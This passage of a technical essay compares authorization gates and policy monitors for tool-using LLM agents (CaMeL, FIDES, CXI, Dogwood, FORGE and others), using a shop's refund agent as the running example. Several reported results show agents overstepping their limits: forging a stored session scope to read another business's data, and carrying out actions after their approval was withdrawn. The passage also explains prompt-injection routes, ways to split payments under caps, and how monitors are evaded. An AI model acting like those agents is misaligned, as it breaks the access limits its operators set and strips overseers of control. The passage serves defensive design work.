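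Pincer replaces each part of a file's path with a random-looking string, computed with a secret key. The same folder always gets the same string. The model that decides on requests, which Rathee and colleagues call the digital twin, can therefore detect that a file lies outside the folder normally used for the user's tax work, but not that its name contains "taxreturn". An ordinary hash would be weaker, because a language model may have memorized the hashes of common words. These scrambled paths are the actx in the definition.

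The twin then votes three times, and Pincer grants access only if all three votes are in favour. The first vote uses the user's own prompts and the scrambled paths. The second also uses the file's contents and the agent's stated reason. The third uses a provisional access policy that the twin wrote when the task began. Grant integrity follows because access requires the first vote to be in favour, and that vote doesn't depend on uctx.

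The theorem does not guarantee that the first vote is correct. Rathee and colleagues tested Pincer on invented work histories for a software developer, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and a litigator, using Muse Spark 1.2. The table covers only cases in which the agent requested the file in question.

| | Forbidden requests granted, developer | Forbidden requests granted, litigator | Legitimate requests granted, developer | Legitimate requests granted, litigator |
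| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model judge that reads everything and keeps its own memory | 61.9% | 32.6% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Pincer | 28.4% | 8.1% | 89.7% | 90.9% |

Pincer wrongly granted more than a quarter of the developer's forbidden requests without violating grant integrity, because the first vote had also been wrong. Grant integrity rules out only bad grants caused by persuasion from untrusted text. The shop's base tier can avoid the other cause, an initial misjudgment, more easily because its rules compare numbers and accounts and need no model.

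### Effects, claims and payloads

The agent writes every argument of a call, so applying the inequality strictly would put all of them in $U$ and leave the engine almost nothing to read. But false arguments have different consequences depending on which argument is false.

Some arguments, such as the amount of a refund, determine the action's effect. An attacker who changes the amount in the call also changes the amount refunded, so a rule can safely read it from the call, provided that the tool executes exactly the value that the engine checked. Such an argument is part of $a$ rather than of $U$.

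Other arguments are claims about the world, such as "a supervisor approved this" or "the order is a week old". The payment goes through whether or not they are true. A rule should take these facts from a system that neither the agent nor the customer can write to, or else let the claim raise the tier but never lower it. Checking the claim's format doesn't help. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested a check that only required calls to have the right structure, and the check let an unauthorized action through in all 192 cases.

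Payloads are arguments whose effect nobody can determine from the text, such as code, shell commands and database queries. Rathee and colleagues describe how a classifier in Claude Code blocks a command that deletes all files but allows `python3 test.py`, even if `test.py` contains the same command. A rule about the payload's text is therefore of little use. Santos-Grueiro instead proposes that trusted code first compute the effect, so that a rule can be applied to it. For a change to a code repository, the effect consists of the starting version, the affected files, and their old and new contents. For a database query, it includes the parsed statement, the role it runs under and the tables it may write. The effects of a shell command are harder to compute in advance, so the system has to confine the command to a sandbox and assign the tier by what the sandbox allows.

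| Kind of argument | Example | How it should enter a rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixes the effect | Amount, destination account | Read it from the call, and make the tool execute that exact value |
| Claim about the world | Approval, order date, reason for the refund | Look it up in a trusted record, or let it only raise the tier |
| Payload | Script, database query, shell command | Compute or confine the effect, then apply the rule to that |

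An argument can be of more than one kind. The order number determines which order the shop marks as refunded, but it is also an implicit claim that the customer complained about that order.

Sometimes the safest way to handle a tool argument is to remove it. Baig and colleagues tested agents on a service that stored data for many separate businesses, using logins that covered several of them. In one version, the tool had an argument naming the business, and the service correctly checked it against the login. The agents tried to read another business's data 26 times and succeeded every time, because the login covered that business too. In another version, the tool had no such argument and the service took the business from the session, so no tool call could request another business's data. Agents still got around this in 12 of 56 trials by forging the stored session scope, which they could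 write to.

The shop could likewise shorten its tool to `issue_refund(order, amount)` and have the payment system fill in the account the customer paid from. A new account number in a ticket could then not redirect the refund. Customers who have closed the card they paid with would need a member of staff to arrange their refund.

### Who influenced a value

Suppose a customer has two orders, 4821 and 4822, and a ticket steers the agent from the first to the second. The agent copies "4822" from the shop's own database. The characters come from a trusted source, but the ticket determined which order the agent picked.

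Santos-Grueiro distinguishes between the provenance of bytes (where the characters came from) and the provenance of influence (everything that could have affected the choice), and his system uses the second. If a ticket prompted the agent to choose a tool, the tool's name counts as untrusted even if it comes from the shop's official list. The influences on a value include all the text visible to whatever produced it, and a summary inherits the influences of everything it summarizes.

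Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, write down how such records combine. Each value carries a set of sources $O$ and a trust level $\tau$, along with a list of outstanding checks. When two values produce a third,

$$\text{merge}\big((O_1, \tau_1), (O_2, \tau_2)\big) = \big(O_1 \cup O_2,\; \min(\tau_1, \tau_2)\big)$$

so no source ever disappears and ordinary processing never increases trust.

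This rule severely limits what an ordinary agent can do, because once the model has read one ticket, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with optional attacks. This test used GPT-4o, an old model by now, and included no attacks. The figures are the share of tasks completed.

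| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES, their own design, recovers part of the loss by hiding untrusted text from the planning model. When a tool returns an email, FIDES stores the body in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If the task requires reading the text, a second model without tools reads it and puts its answer in a new variable. The planning model's decisions therefore remain trusted even as untrusted text moves through the system. Travel is the exception in the table because its policies already allowed many actions after the model had read untrusted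 text, so FIDES only added complications.

CaMeL goes further and fixes the plan before it reads any untrusted data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls, while a separate model without tools extracts data from emails or web pages. An injection can change the value of a variable but can't add a step to the program. Each value also carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, which policies check before a tool call runs.

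Such tracking is easy to get subtly wrong. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a leak in CaMeL that comes from an old problem in programming languages. A program sets a flag to true, then runs or skips a line that changes it to false, depending on a secret. CaMeL marks the flag as secret only if that line runs. Otherwise the flag stays public, although its value reveals the secret. In principle, an untrusted value could determine a flag in the same way, and the flag would still count as trusted. Garby and colleagues built a small language for agents, with proofs checked in Lean that cover this case.

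FIDES and CaMeL both assume that the user's request can be trusted. That assumption fails for the support agent, because its user is the customer. The shop would have to supply the trusted request itself, perhaps "look up the order in this ticket and refund it if it qualifies", and the ticket would then provide data for that plan. If the request were only "deal with this ticket", the ticket would determine the plan. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that attacks succeed far more often on such tasks, where the user names no action and defers to the content.

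PACT, designed by Fan and colleagues, lets untrusted text reach the model and checks each argument of the resulting call. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to a manager. The email's body must depend on the page, but the recipient must not. A check that gives one verdict for the whole call either blocks this email or allows an attack in which the page also supplies the recipient. PACT assigns each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and each role has a minimum level of trust. The ticket could then influence `body` in the shop's `send_email(to, body)`, but not `to`.

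### Releasing one value into one field

To be useful, a support agent must act on some of the information in a ticket, since only the customer knows which order went wrong. The shop therefore needs a controlled way to let the agent act on some untrusted values.

In Santos-Grueiro's system, trusted code can issue a typed release. It takes a candidate value from untrusted text, puts it in a standard form, validates it against trusted records and releases it into one named field. The general rule is

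$$W \not\to X \quad \text{unless} \quad W \to D_{\text{authorized}} \to X$$

where $W$ is writable context, $X$ a protected field and $D$ a typed release for that field. For the shop, the code would find an order number in the ticket, confirm that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and release the number into `order`. The same digits could not enter `amount`, and the sentence around them would remain untrusted.

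The protection here comes mostly from the validation, which limits the attacker's choice to the customer's own orders. A customer with two orders can still name the wrong one, so the tier rules need to be acceptable for every value that the validation lets through. The release into `amount` likewise needs a ceiling at the recorded price.

FIDES limits releases by the amount of information they carry. The second model may have to answer yes or no, or choose from a fixed list, and a policy can then accept the answer in an otherwise trusted decision. Costa and colleagues reason, correctly, that one bit is too small to contain an injected instruction, so the limit prevents an attacker from hijacking the plan. It does not protect against false claims, because one bit is enough to convey an approval. A false yes to "does this email ask for a meeting?" is fairly harmless, but a false yes to "has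 finance approved the refund?" would let the attacker control the whole decision.

Information-flow theory labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness. Its strictest guarantee, noninterference, would forbid untrusted inputs from affecting trusted outputs in any way. Practical systems need exceptions, such as declassification, which makes a secret public, and endorsement, which treats an untrusted value as trusted. Declassification is robust if an attacker can't influence which secrets the system releases. Costa and colleagues achieve a form of robust declassification by permitting consequential actions only when they result from trusted context. If such an action sends out confidential data, the user presumably meant it to.

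The shop's releases need the matching safeguard for endorsement. The ticket may supply the order number, but trusted code must determine which check applies and which field receives the result. If the agent could choose between a strict validator and a lax one, an attacker could use the ticket to influence that choice and so endorse their own data. Garby and colleagues make endorsement an explicit command in their language, so a reviewer can find every place where a program uses it. They also prove that endorsing a value leaves the guarantee for secrets intact.

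Grant integrity is a one-sided variant of noninterference that allows untrusted context to affect the decision, but never in the attacker's favour. A typed release deliberately weakens this property by moving one validated value from $U$ to $T$. The guarantee then depends on whether the validation was strong enough for that field.

### One refund in six steps

Santos-Grueiro's system, Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), combines these ideas in a gate that every action must pass. He built it mainly for coding agents, but its six steps also apply to a $150 refund on order 4821.

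1. The gate writes the request in a standard form, with the order, the amount in cents and the exact card. This record, the action manifest, also includes a one-time number, the version of the policy and the relevant state of the shop's records. All later checks refer to a digest of the manifest, so any change to the request invalidates them.
2. It checks each protected field. The order number came from the ticket and has a release, because the order belongs to the logged-in customer. The amount has one because it does not exceed the recorded price. The card comes from the payments database.
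3. It checks the effect. For a refund the fields already fix the effect, so the gate only has to confirm that the payment system will read them the same way, for instance in dollars rather than euros. A script would need a full computation of its effect here.
4. It checks whether the refund may happen at all, since correct fields don't show that a payment is due now, or due twice. The gate looks for a capability, in this case a single-use permission from the shop for one refund on this ticket.
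5. It marks the capability as spent in a ledger and receives a lease, which permits one execution. If the agent repeats the call after a network error, the ledger recognizes the repeat and issues no second lease.
6. The payment tool executes the manifest, and accepts no call without a lease.

CXI only admits or rejects, so the shop would have to add its tiers, most simply between the third and fourth steps. The engine would compute the tier from the manifest, and for tier 2 the shop would issue the capability only after a staff member approved that manifest. An approval for 600 dollars on one order could then never release a payment on another order, although the shop would still have to decide how long each approval stays valid.

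If the ticket asks for the money to go to a new account, the second step fails because only the ticket supports the account field. CXI would reject the call. But the shop's own rules put a 150-dollar refund of this kind in tier 2, so the reviewer's approval would have to authorize the account. An "approved" that the agent copied from the ticket would not count, because the approval field accepts only a reference to the shop's approval records.

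### What the designs trust and what they cost

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) also relies on capabilities. Its policy engine issues a signed token for each call. In the paper's banking example, the token lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The policy also lists sensitive arguments, such as the recipient, and the engine refuses a call if only untrusted text supports the value of one of these arguments. A value that also appears in the user's own request passes. The engine checks where a value came from, not what led the agent to choose it, so if the user mentioned two accounts, an attacker could still steer the agent to the wrong one.

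On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% on GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero on GPT-5.4. Some of the attacks that still succeeded aimed only to produce a misleading answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent. The rest used arguments or data fields that the policy left unmarked.

AgentCap also shows how a defence can help an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working. Every refused call lowers the agent's trust score by 30%. The score starts at 0.8, so three refusals in a row bring it to 0.27, below the 0.3 threshold at which AgentCap revokes all the agent's permissions. A ticket that provokes three refused calls could therefore shut down the shop's refunds.

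The next table compares the designs. Every one of them also trusts its own enforcement code and the people who write its policies.

| Design | What else it has to trust | Cost in completed work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL | The user's request and the plan written from it | 30.9% of tasks completed, against 59.8% with no defence (GPT-4o mini) |
| FIDES | The user's request and the labels on incoming data | 52.5% of banking tasks, against 98.8% (GPT-4o) |
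| PACT | The role of each argument and the inferred source of each value | 46.4% of tasks, against 59.8% (GPT-4o mini) |
| AgentCap | The marking of sensitive arguments and untrusted fields | 3.1 percentage points fewer tasks (GPT-4o), 7.2 fewer (GPT-5.4) |
| Pincer | The user's prompts, the twin model and the operating system | Refuses about 10% of legitimate file requests |
| CXI | Its validators and its record of influences | 231 of 400 coding tasks completed, with no undefended comparison |

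The figures for CaMeL and PACT both come from Fan and colleagues and can be compared. The rest come from different tests, so AgentCap's small loss doesn't show that it is the best design. Garby and colleagues report a similar loss for CaMeL, which completes half as many banking tasks when its policy checks are on. Some designs are also slower and more expensive to run. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simple filters because it has to write a program, sometimes repair it, and call a second model. Rathee and colleagues' other gated designs used two to five times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and Pincer used two to three times as many as those designs. The checks in PACT and AgentCap take less than a millisecond.

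The security results need as much care. Fan and colleagues report that PACT stopped every attack on GPT-4o mini, but the undefended model already resisted 24 of the benchmark's 27 attacks (88.9%), so the perfect score reflects only three more. On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic setup assigned 87.1% of roles correctly and identified the source of a value correctly only 77.4% of the time, so a company that relied on it without review would have many wrong labels. Costa and colleagues found that no real attack got past FIDES with its checks on, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent. But they had labelled a field as untrusted whenever the benchmark contained an attack through it, and the shop has no list of the fields attackers will use.

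It makes sense for the shop to start with the easiest measures, which are deleting the account argument and looking up the price. Neither needs influence tracking, and together they remove the two simplest ways to steal a refund. Influence tracking becomes worthwhile when the agent has to choose among many tools or pass text from one to another.

### What zero escapes means

Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 episodes in which an agent worked on a code repository. He observed no escape, that is, no action that ran even though a field, its effect or the call itself lacked authority.

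| Outcome | Episodes |
| --- | --- |
| Task completed safely | 231 |
| Agent's output could not be parsed | 73 |
| No authorization for the effect | 61 |
| Action authorized and run, but task not achieved | 35 |
| Observed escapes | 0 |

In separate adversarial tests, models proposed unauthorized values in 196 of 300 cases in one set and 407 of 522 in another, and none of these reached execution. This is good evidence that the gate enforces its policy in similar situations.

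Zero escapes in 400 episodes is weaker evidence about the future. If the episodes were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75% at the usual 95% confidence, because $(1 - 0.0075)^{400} \approx 0.05$. For a shop with 10,000 tickets a month, that allows up to 75 escapes a month. Counting only the 266 episodes that ended with an action running raises the limit to 1.1%. As Baig and colleagues point out, passing a number of trials limits how high the failure rate is likely to be but doesn't show that failure is impossible.

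Attackers also adapt their injections rather than sampling them at random. Ma and colleagues built a tool that repeatedly rewrites an injection, using only whether each version worked as feedback. PIGuard, a classifier that screens incoming text, had blocked every standard attack on an agent using GPT-4o mini, but it failed 28.0% of the time against the rewritten attacks. Defences that restrict what the agent can do held up better, and Progent was the only one of five apparently near-perfect defences that the tool didn't break. This supports designs like CXI, whose gate does not depend on how an injection is worded. But a gate of fixed rules fails because of a bug or an oversight rather than chance, and an attacker who finds the flaw can exploit it every time.

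The tested system may also differ from the one with the guarantee. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove properties of a strict version of their monitor but tested a more lenient version that can restore calls after a proposed block. An adaptive search for attacks on the lenient version, which the proof does not cover, failed on all 30 of its targets.

An attack counts as an escape only if it breaks the policy. When Santos-Grueiro audited his own policies, which covered 24 kinds of action, he found 18 faults on the first pass, nine of them serious. The faults included payloads that the policy treated as plain data, and approvals in ordinary language. He corrected these. Otherwise, the gate would have let the corresponding attacks through, and the count of escapes would still have been zero.

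## Risk that depends on earlier actions and on timing

Suppose a customer requests a refund of the 950 dollars paid for order 4821. A single refund of 950 dollars is in tier 2 and waits for approval. But the agent can also issue five refunds of 190 dollars to the original account. Each is below 200 dollars and therefore in tier 1, so the shop pays out the same 950 dollars without anyone reviewing it. A customer can ask for the split in a ticket, and an agent trying to finish its task after a delay may split the refund without being asked.

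Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so it can account for earlier refunds only if the gateway supplies them as an attribute. Mondl and colleagues list this as a limitation of their Cedar rules for medical agents, some of which concern the order of actions, such as checking for allergies before prescribing a drug.

### Keeping a running total

Let $s$ be the amount the shop has already refunded on an order and $x$ the amount of the new refund. The shop can apply its thresholds to the sum:

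$$\text{tier} = \min(3,\; b(s + x) + d)$$

The first refund of 190 dollars is still in tier 1. The second brings the total to 380 dollars, so it waits for approval, as do the next three. A sixth would bring the total to 1,140 dollars, and the engine would refuse it. In Cedar, the shop adds a policy that blocks unattended refunds unless the total is known and low enough:

```
@id("running-total")
forbid (principal, action == Action::"RefundUnattended", resource)
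unless { resource has refundedSoFar &&
         resource.refundedSoFar + context.amount < 200 };
```

Refunds with approval need a similar policy with a limit of 1,000 dollars, and `other-account-large` must also use the total. The payments system must store `refundedSoFar` where the agent can't write to it.

Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, gives a simpler rule that allows one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. If order $i$ cost $p_i$, the agent can never refund more than $\sum_i p_i$ in total, even under prompt injection. This bound is exact but loose, since it equals everything customers have paid. The rule also blocks the second refund when an honest customer returns two items from the same order a week apart.

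### Rules over histories

A running total summarizes the history, meaning the actions that have already taken effect and their results. Other rules need different summaries.

| Kind of rule | Example in the shop | What the engine has to remember |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prerequisite | Look up an order before refunding it | Which orders the agent has looked up |
| Prohibition after an event | No email to outsiders after reading the customer list | Whether the agent has read the list |
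| Rate limit | At most 20 refunds an hour | The times of recent refunds |
| Cumulative cap | Less than 200 dollars unattended per order | The total for each order |
| Single-use approval | One payment per approval | Which approvals the agent has used |

The shop could write code to compute an attribute for each rule, but each added piece of code could contain mistakes. In some newer policy languages, the engine does this bookkeeping.

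### Dogwood

AWS released one of these languages, Dogwood, in August 2026. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, Dogwood keeps Cedar's decision rule and accepts every valid Cedar policy. It adds a `temporal` block, whose conditions refer to earlier events. The engine records a request event when it authorizes a call, a response event when the tool succeeds, and an error event when the engine denies the call or the tool fails.

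AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a cumulative budget for bank transfers. The following version adapts it to the shop, on the assumption that `issue_refund` pays at once and a separate tool submits refunds for approval:

```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (paid: Long).
    (sum x for (x: Long), (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h
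        (AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.order: context.input.order,
          input.amount: x } && tp(t)))) == paid
    && paid >= 200
};
```

The expression `formerly within 24h` finds refund requests from the past day, including the current one, and the `input.order` line keeps only those for the same order. The engine then adds up their amounts. The variable `t` holds the time of each event, so two $190 refunds count separately. The second refund brings `paid` to 380, and the engine denies it.

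The word `request` in this policy affects which transfers it allows. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* gives AWS's example of three transfers of 2,000 dollars that arrive together under a cap of 5,000. A policy that adds up requests denies the third, while one that adds up responses allows all three because no transfer has finished yet.

One of AWS's sample policies appears to have this weakness. It is meant to limit each approval to a single use, so it permits a transfer only if no transfer has completed since the approval. Two transfers sent at the same time would both pass, because neither has completed when the engine checks the other. AWS advises developers to wait for one action's response before starting another that depends on it, but a compromised agent doesn't have to wait.

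Another sample policy permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. This prevents the agent from sending money to an account number it made up. It doesn't prevent an attacker from getting the agent to look up the attacker's account first, so the protection from a rule about order depends on how well the earlier step is checked.

The larger limit is that Dogwood keeps a separate history for each AgentCore session, and the caller supplies the session ID. A new session starts with an empty history, and AWS warns that such a rate limit is not a security control against a determined caller. If the shop opens a session for each ticket, a customer can open five tickets and collect 190 dollars from each. The time window can't exceed 24 hours, so a customer can also get around the cap by collecting one refund a day. Whenever an administrator adds or changes a temporal policy,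 the service ends the open sessions, which resets their totals. The shop is better off keeping the refund total in its payments database. Dogwood suits rules about the order of steps within one ticket.

Dogwood also makes policies harder to check before deployment. InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools do not work on temporal conditions, which is why AWS made a separate language instead of extending Cedar.

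### Following influence through an event graph

A log records the order of events but not whether one affected another. This matters when several agents work in parallel, because one may have read the customer list while another, which never received any of it, writes an email. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present FORGE, a monitor that records a graph instead. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge leads from each event to any later event it may have influenced.

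Policies for FORGE are written in Datalog, a language for database queries in which rules derive new facts from old ones. A rule for the shop could look like this:

```
Private(e) :- ReadsCustomerList(e).
Private(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Private(f).
Deny(a)    :- SendsOutside(a), Private(a).
```

The first line marks any event that reads the customer list. The second marks every event that depends on a marked event, directly or through other events. The last denies any marked outgoing message. Palumbo and colleagues' version denies the message only if untrusted text also influenced it.

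FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy derives a denial for it, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant action and supplies accurate facts. A missing edge in the graph can let a forbidden action through, because Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false. An extra edge may cause an unnecessary refusal.

| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injected instructions to email secret files, successful attacks | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
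| Unauthorized queries by drug-safety agents, 15 runs | 40 | 0 |
| Airline customer service, tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer service, tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |

In customer service, enforcement helped because agents were told why an action was blocked and could correct themselves. Most of the airline gain came from GPT-5.2, which rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly. Some airline rules depend on the customer's stated reason for cancelling, which works in a benchmark, but in practice customers could benefit from lying.

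Palumbo and colleagues also ran FORGE on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and the stricter information-flow rules of FIDES, and agents completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. The engine was the same, so the lower completion rate came from the stricter policy. In the customer-service tests, the engine's median decision time was less than a millisecond.

FORGE waits to decide until its graph contains everything the action depends on. That is enough for rules about influence but not for a cap on spending. Two refunds that the agent issues in parallel do not depend on each other, so a rule that added up only the events each refund depends on would miss the other refund. *Tether*, the monitor for command-line agents, also keeps a state that changes with earlier actions.

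### What a gate can enforce

No language can make every rule about histories enforceable. Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor which watches a program run, and can only stop it, enforces nothing beyond safety properties. Let a policy $P$ be the set of acceptable infinite histories. It is a safety property if

$$x \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists n\; \forall y : \; x_{\leq n}\, y \notin P$$

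where $x_{\leq n}$ is the first $n$ actions of $x$ and $y$ is any continuation. Every unacceptable history then contains a moment after which nothing can repair it. For a cap, this is the refund that takes the total above the limit.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this to agents whose actions nobody can undo. A gate receives each proposed action before it takes effect and may allow it, block it or substitute another. Ray requires that the gate never let an unacceptable history happen and never interfere with an agent whose actions comply. A gate can meet both requirements for a nonempty policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and a program can determine whether a finite history is still acceptable. Ray's main version also limits the gate's memory to registers and counters.

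If $P$ is a safety property, the gate can enforce it by tracking the history and blocking any action that would make the history unacceptable. To prove the converse, suppose $P$ is not a safety property. Then there is an unacceptable infinite history whose every finite prefix can be extended to an acceptable one. The gate has to allow each action in this history because the agent may still comply later, so it ends up allowing the whole history.

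"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is such a policy. An unconfirmed payment may still be confirmed later, so no finite history permanently violates the policy. The gate interferes with an agent that would have confirmed the payment if it blocks it, but it can't produce the confirmation if it lets the payment through. A monitor that can delay actions could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both, but this works only if the agent can confirm a payment that hasn't happened.

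Requiring confirmation within a day doesn't help much, because by the time a monitor can detect the failure, the money has already gone. The shop can instead choose a related rule that a gate can enforce, such as "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". A gate can't enforce the shop's promise to repay double charges within a day, because it can't make anyone pay. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's roadmap includes rules about what must eventually happen, which would need something besides a gate, such as a scheduled job.

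Ray's theorem assumes that the gate receives correct facts, and deals separately with facts that a model has to judge. It has no separate result for human approval, and such approval fits the formal model only if the person never approves an action that breaks the policy.

### Checking history rules in advance

A gate can apply a rule step by step even when nobody can predict what the rule will do over all possible histories. Ray considers whether a policy ever forbids anything, which is about the simplest property to analyze. No program can determine this for every policy if rules can use two counters that go up and down and can test whether each is zero.

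This is because two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, a classic result about Minsky machines. Someone could write a policy that uses its counters to simulate a program and forbids an action only when the program halts. A tool that could determine whether such a policy ever forbids an action could then determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

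Simple caps avoid the problem. In Ray's decidable class, counters only go up, and a rule may compare a counter only with a fixed number. The rules may keep a counter for each recipient or customer, but a rule about one customer can't use another's counter. Two simplifications make the analysis finite. Once a counter has passed its cap, its exact value no longer matters, so the tool can treat all higher values as one. Since the same rules apply to every customer, the tool needs to examine only one. The analysis is in PSPACE, so the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the policy, though it may still take a very long time.

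This class covers daily caps per recipient, authentication before access, and a ban on all messages after a user withdraws permission. It excludes a rule that a customer's total refunds may never exceed their total purchases, because that rule compares two counters. Ray notes that such comparisons can restore the full power of counters that go down. This rule may still be easy to analyse, but no tool can handle every policy in a language that allows unrestricted comparisons between counters. An analysis tool for plain caps in a language like Dogwood looks possible.

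### A cap is only as good as its key

Every cap per customer, order or session uses a key to decide which total a refund counts toward. If the cap is $c$, an attacker who can obtain $n$ different keys can collect up to $n \times c$ in refunds. Suppose the shop limits unattended refunds to less than 200 dollars per customer. Someone who controls 50 customer accounts, each with an order, can collect 190 dollars through each, or 9,500 dollars in total. The engine counts correctly, and each account's total stays under the cap.

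| Key | What an attacker needs for a fresh total |
| --- | --- |
| Session ID | A new session |
| Customer account | A new email address |
| Order number | Another paid order |
| None, with one total for the whole shop | Waiting until the total resets |

A good key takes an attacker money or effort to get, and neither the agent nor the customer can invent it. Order numbers are fairly good if the engine checks them against the payments database, because each new one requires a purchase. If refunds are also capped at the purchase price, an attacker can't get back more money than they paid, but can still profit by keeping the goods.

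An attacker can't evade a cap on the whole shop's total by changing the key, so the cap limits the damage even from a method that nobody foresaw. But an attacker can also use up everyone's allowance, and honest customers then have to wait for approval. The shop can set both a tight cap per order and a loose one for the whole shop.

Time can also be part of the key. Ray's daily caps assign each transfer to a day, using the date from a trusted clock, so a customer could receive 190 dollars just before midnight and another 190 just after. A sliding window, such as Dogwood's past 24 hours, prevents this. The choice of tool is another implicit key. If store credit has a separate total, the agent can pay half of an amount through each tool.

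### Between the check and the payment

A decision that was right when the engine made it can be wrong by the time the action takes effect. Suppose a manager approves a 600-dollar refund, then withdraws the approval after learning that the bank has already returned the money. If the agent read the approval before the manager withdrew it and the payment tool doesn't check again, the refund still goes out. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure.

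*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories from three agent products in which an approval did not cover what the agent did. In five, something changed after the approval. For example, a user approved a command that runs a script, and the script's contents changed before the agent ran it. In the other 12, the approval did not match the action from the start. For example, one product displayed a command for approval but hid some of its arguments.

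The remedy he proposes is commit-time authorization (CTA). At the moment an action takes effect, at least one complete and current justification must cover that exact action. A justification can have five parts:

| Part | Question | Example for the 600-dollar refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | Is the permission still in force? | The manager has not withdrawn the approval |
| Premises | Are the facts behind it still true? | The order record is still at version 7 |
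| Dependencies | Have the required earlier steps finished? | The warehouse has checked the returned goods |
| Binding | Is this the action that was approved? | Same order, amount and account |
| Eligibility | May this process still act? | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

All the parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose the manager gives approval A when the order record is at version 7. A partial refund then changes the record to version 8. The manager gives approval B for version 8 and later withdraws it. Approval A is still in force, and approval B names the current version. A program that checks each part separately could take the permission from A and the version from B, although no valid approval covers the order as it now stands. With $J$ for a justification and $i$ for a part, CTA requires

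$$\exists J\; \forall i : \text{valid}_i(J)$$

whereas separate checks establish only

$$\forall i\; \exists J : \text{valid}_i(J)$$

The agent first proposes the refund and names the approvals that might cover it. It can't create or alter evidence. A trusted adapter fetches signed statements from the systems responsible for them, such as the approval service and the order database. A program called CommitGate then goes through the approvals in order and selects the first that passes. For each, it checks that no required part is missing, that the signatures are genuine and that every statement names the same approval. It also checks the current state and compares the approved action with the proposed one.

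This result is provisional because the situation may change a moment later. The payment system repeats the check in the same indivisible operation that makes the payment, for instance while it holds a lock on the records, so that no withdrawal can occur between the check and the payment.

If the approval service is separate from the payment system, one lock can't cover both. Instead, the approval service issues a reservation that is good for one payment of that exact kind and expires soon. The payment system uses up the reservation as it pays. If a reservation lasts $\tau$ seconds and each clock is within $\epsilon$ seconds of the correct time, the payment happens at most $\tau + 2\epsilon$ seconds after the approval service issues the reservation. A manager who withdraws approval during that time may be too late to stop the payment. Shorter reservations reduce this risk but expire unused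 more often.

Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean that every action passing through such a system has a valid justification when it takes effect. The proof assumes that no action bypasses the system, that the policy lists every relevant fact and that the issuers of statements are honest.

He also tested whether agents notice changes without such a system. Their instructions permitted an action only while its approval and conditions still held. During each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table shows how many tasks agents completed without authorization, out of 36 unless otherwise noted. The Claude Fable 5 figures exclude runs that the provider refused to answer.

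| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The three strongest models almost always respected a change when notified of it. Only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool to check for one. Agents couldn't have discovered some of the silent changes, but the models mostly went ahead even when their ordinary tools could have revealed the change. The shop therefore shouldn't rely on the agent to recheck an approval, and a notice doesn't help if an injection has already taken control of the agent.

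In a coding test, agents fixed a bug and then tried to publish the result after the owner had withdrawn permission. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published it in all 12 runs when the service checked only that the code was unchanged, and in none when it also checked the permission. In 11 of the 12 runs with the permission check, they published to a test site instead, which their instructions named as a permitted alternative. We would expect no unauthorized actions in these runs, since the service enforces the same rule that defines an unauthorized action. It is more informative that agents could often continue after a refusal. The permission check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds.

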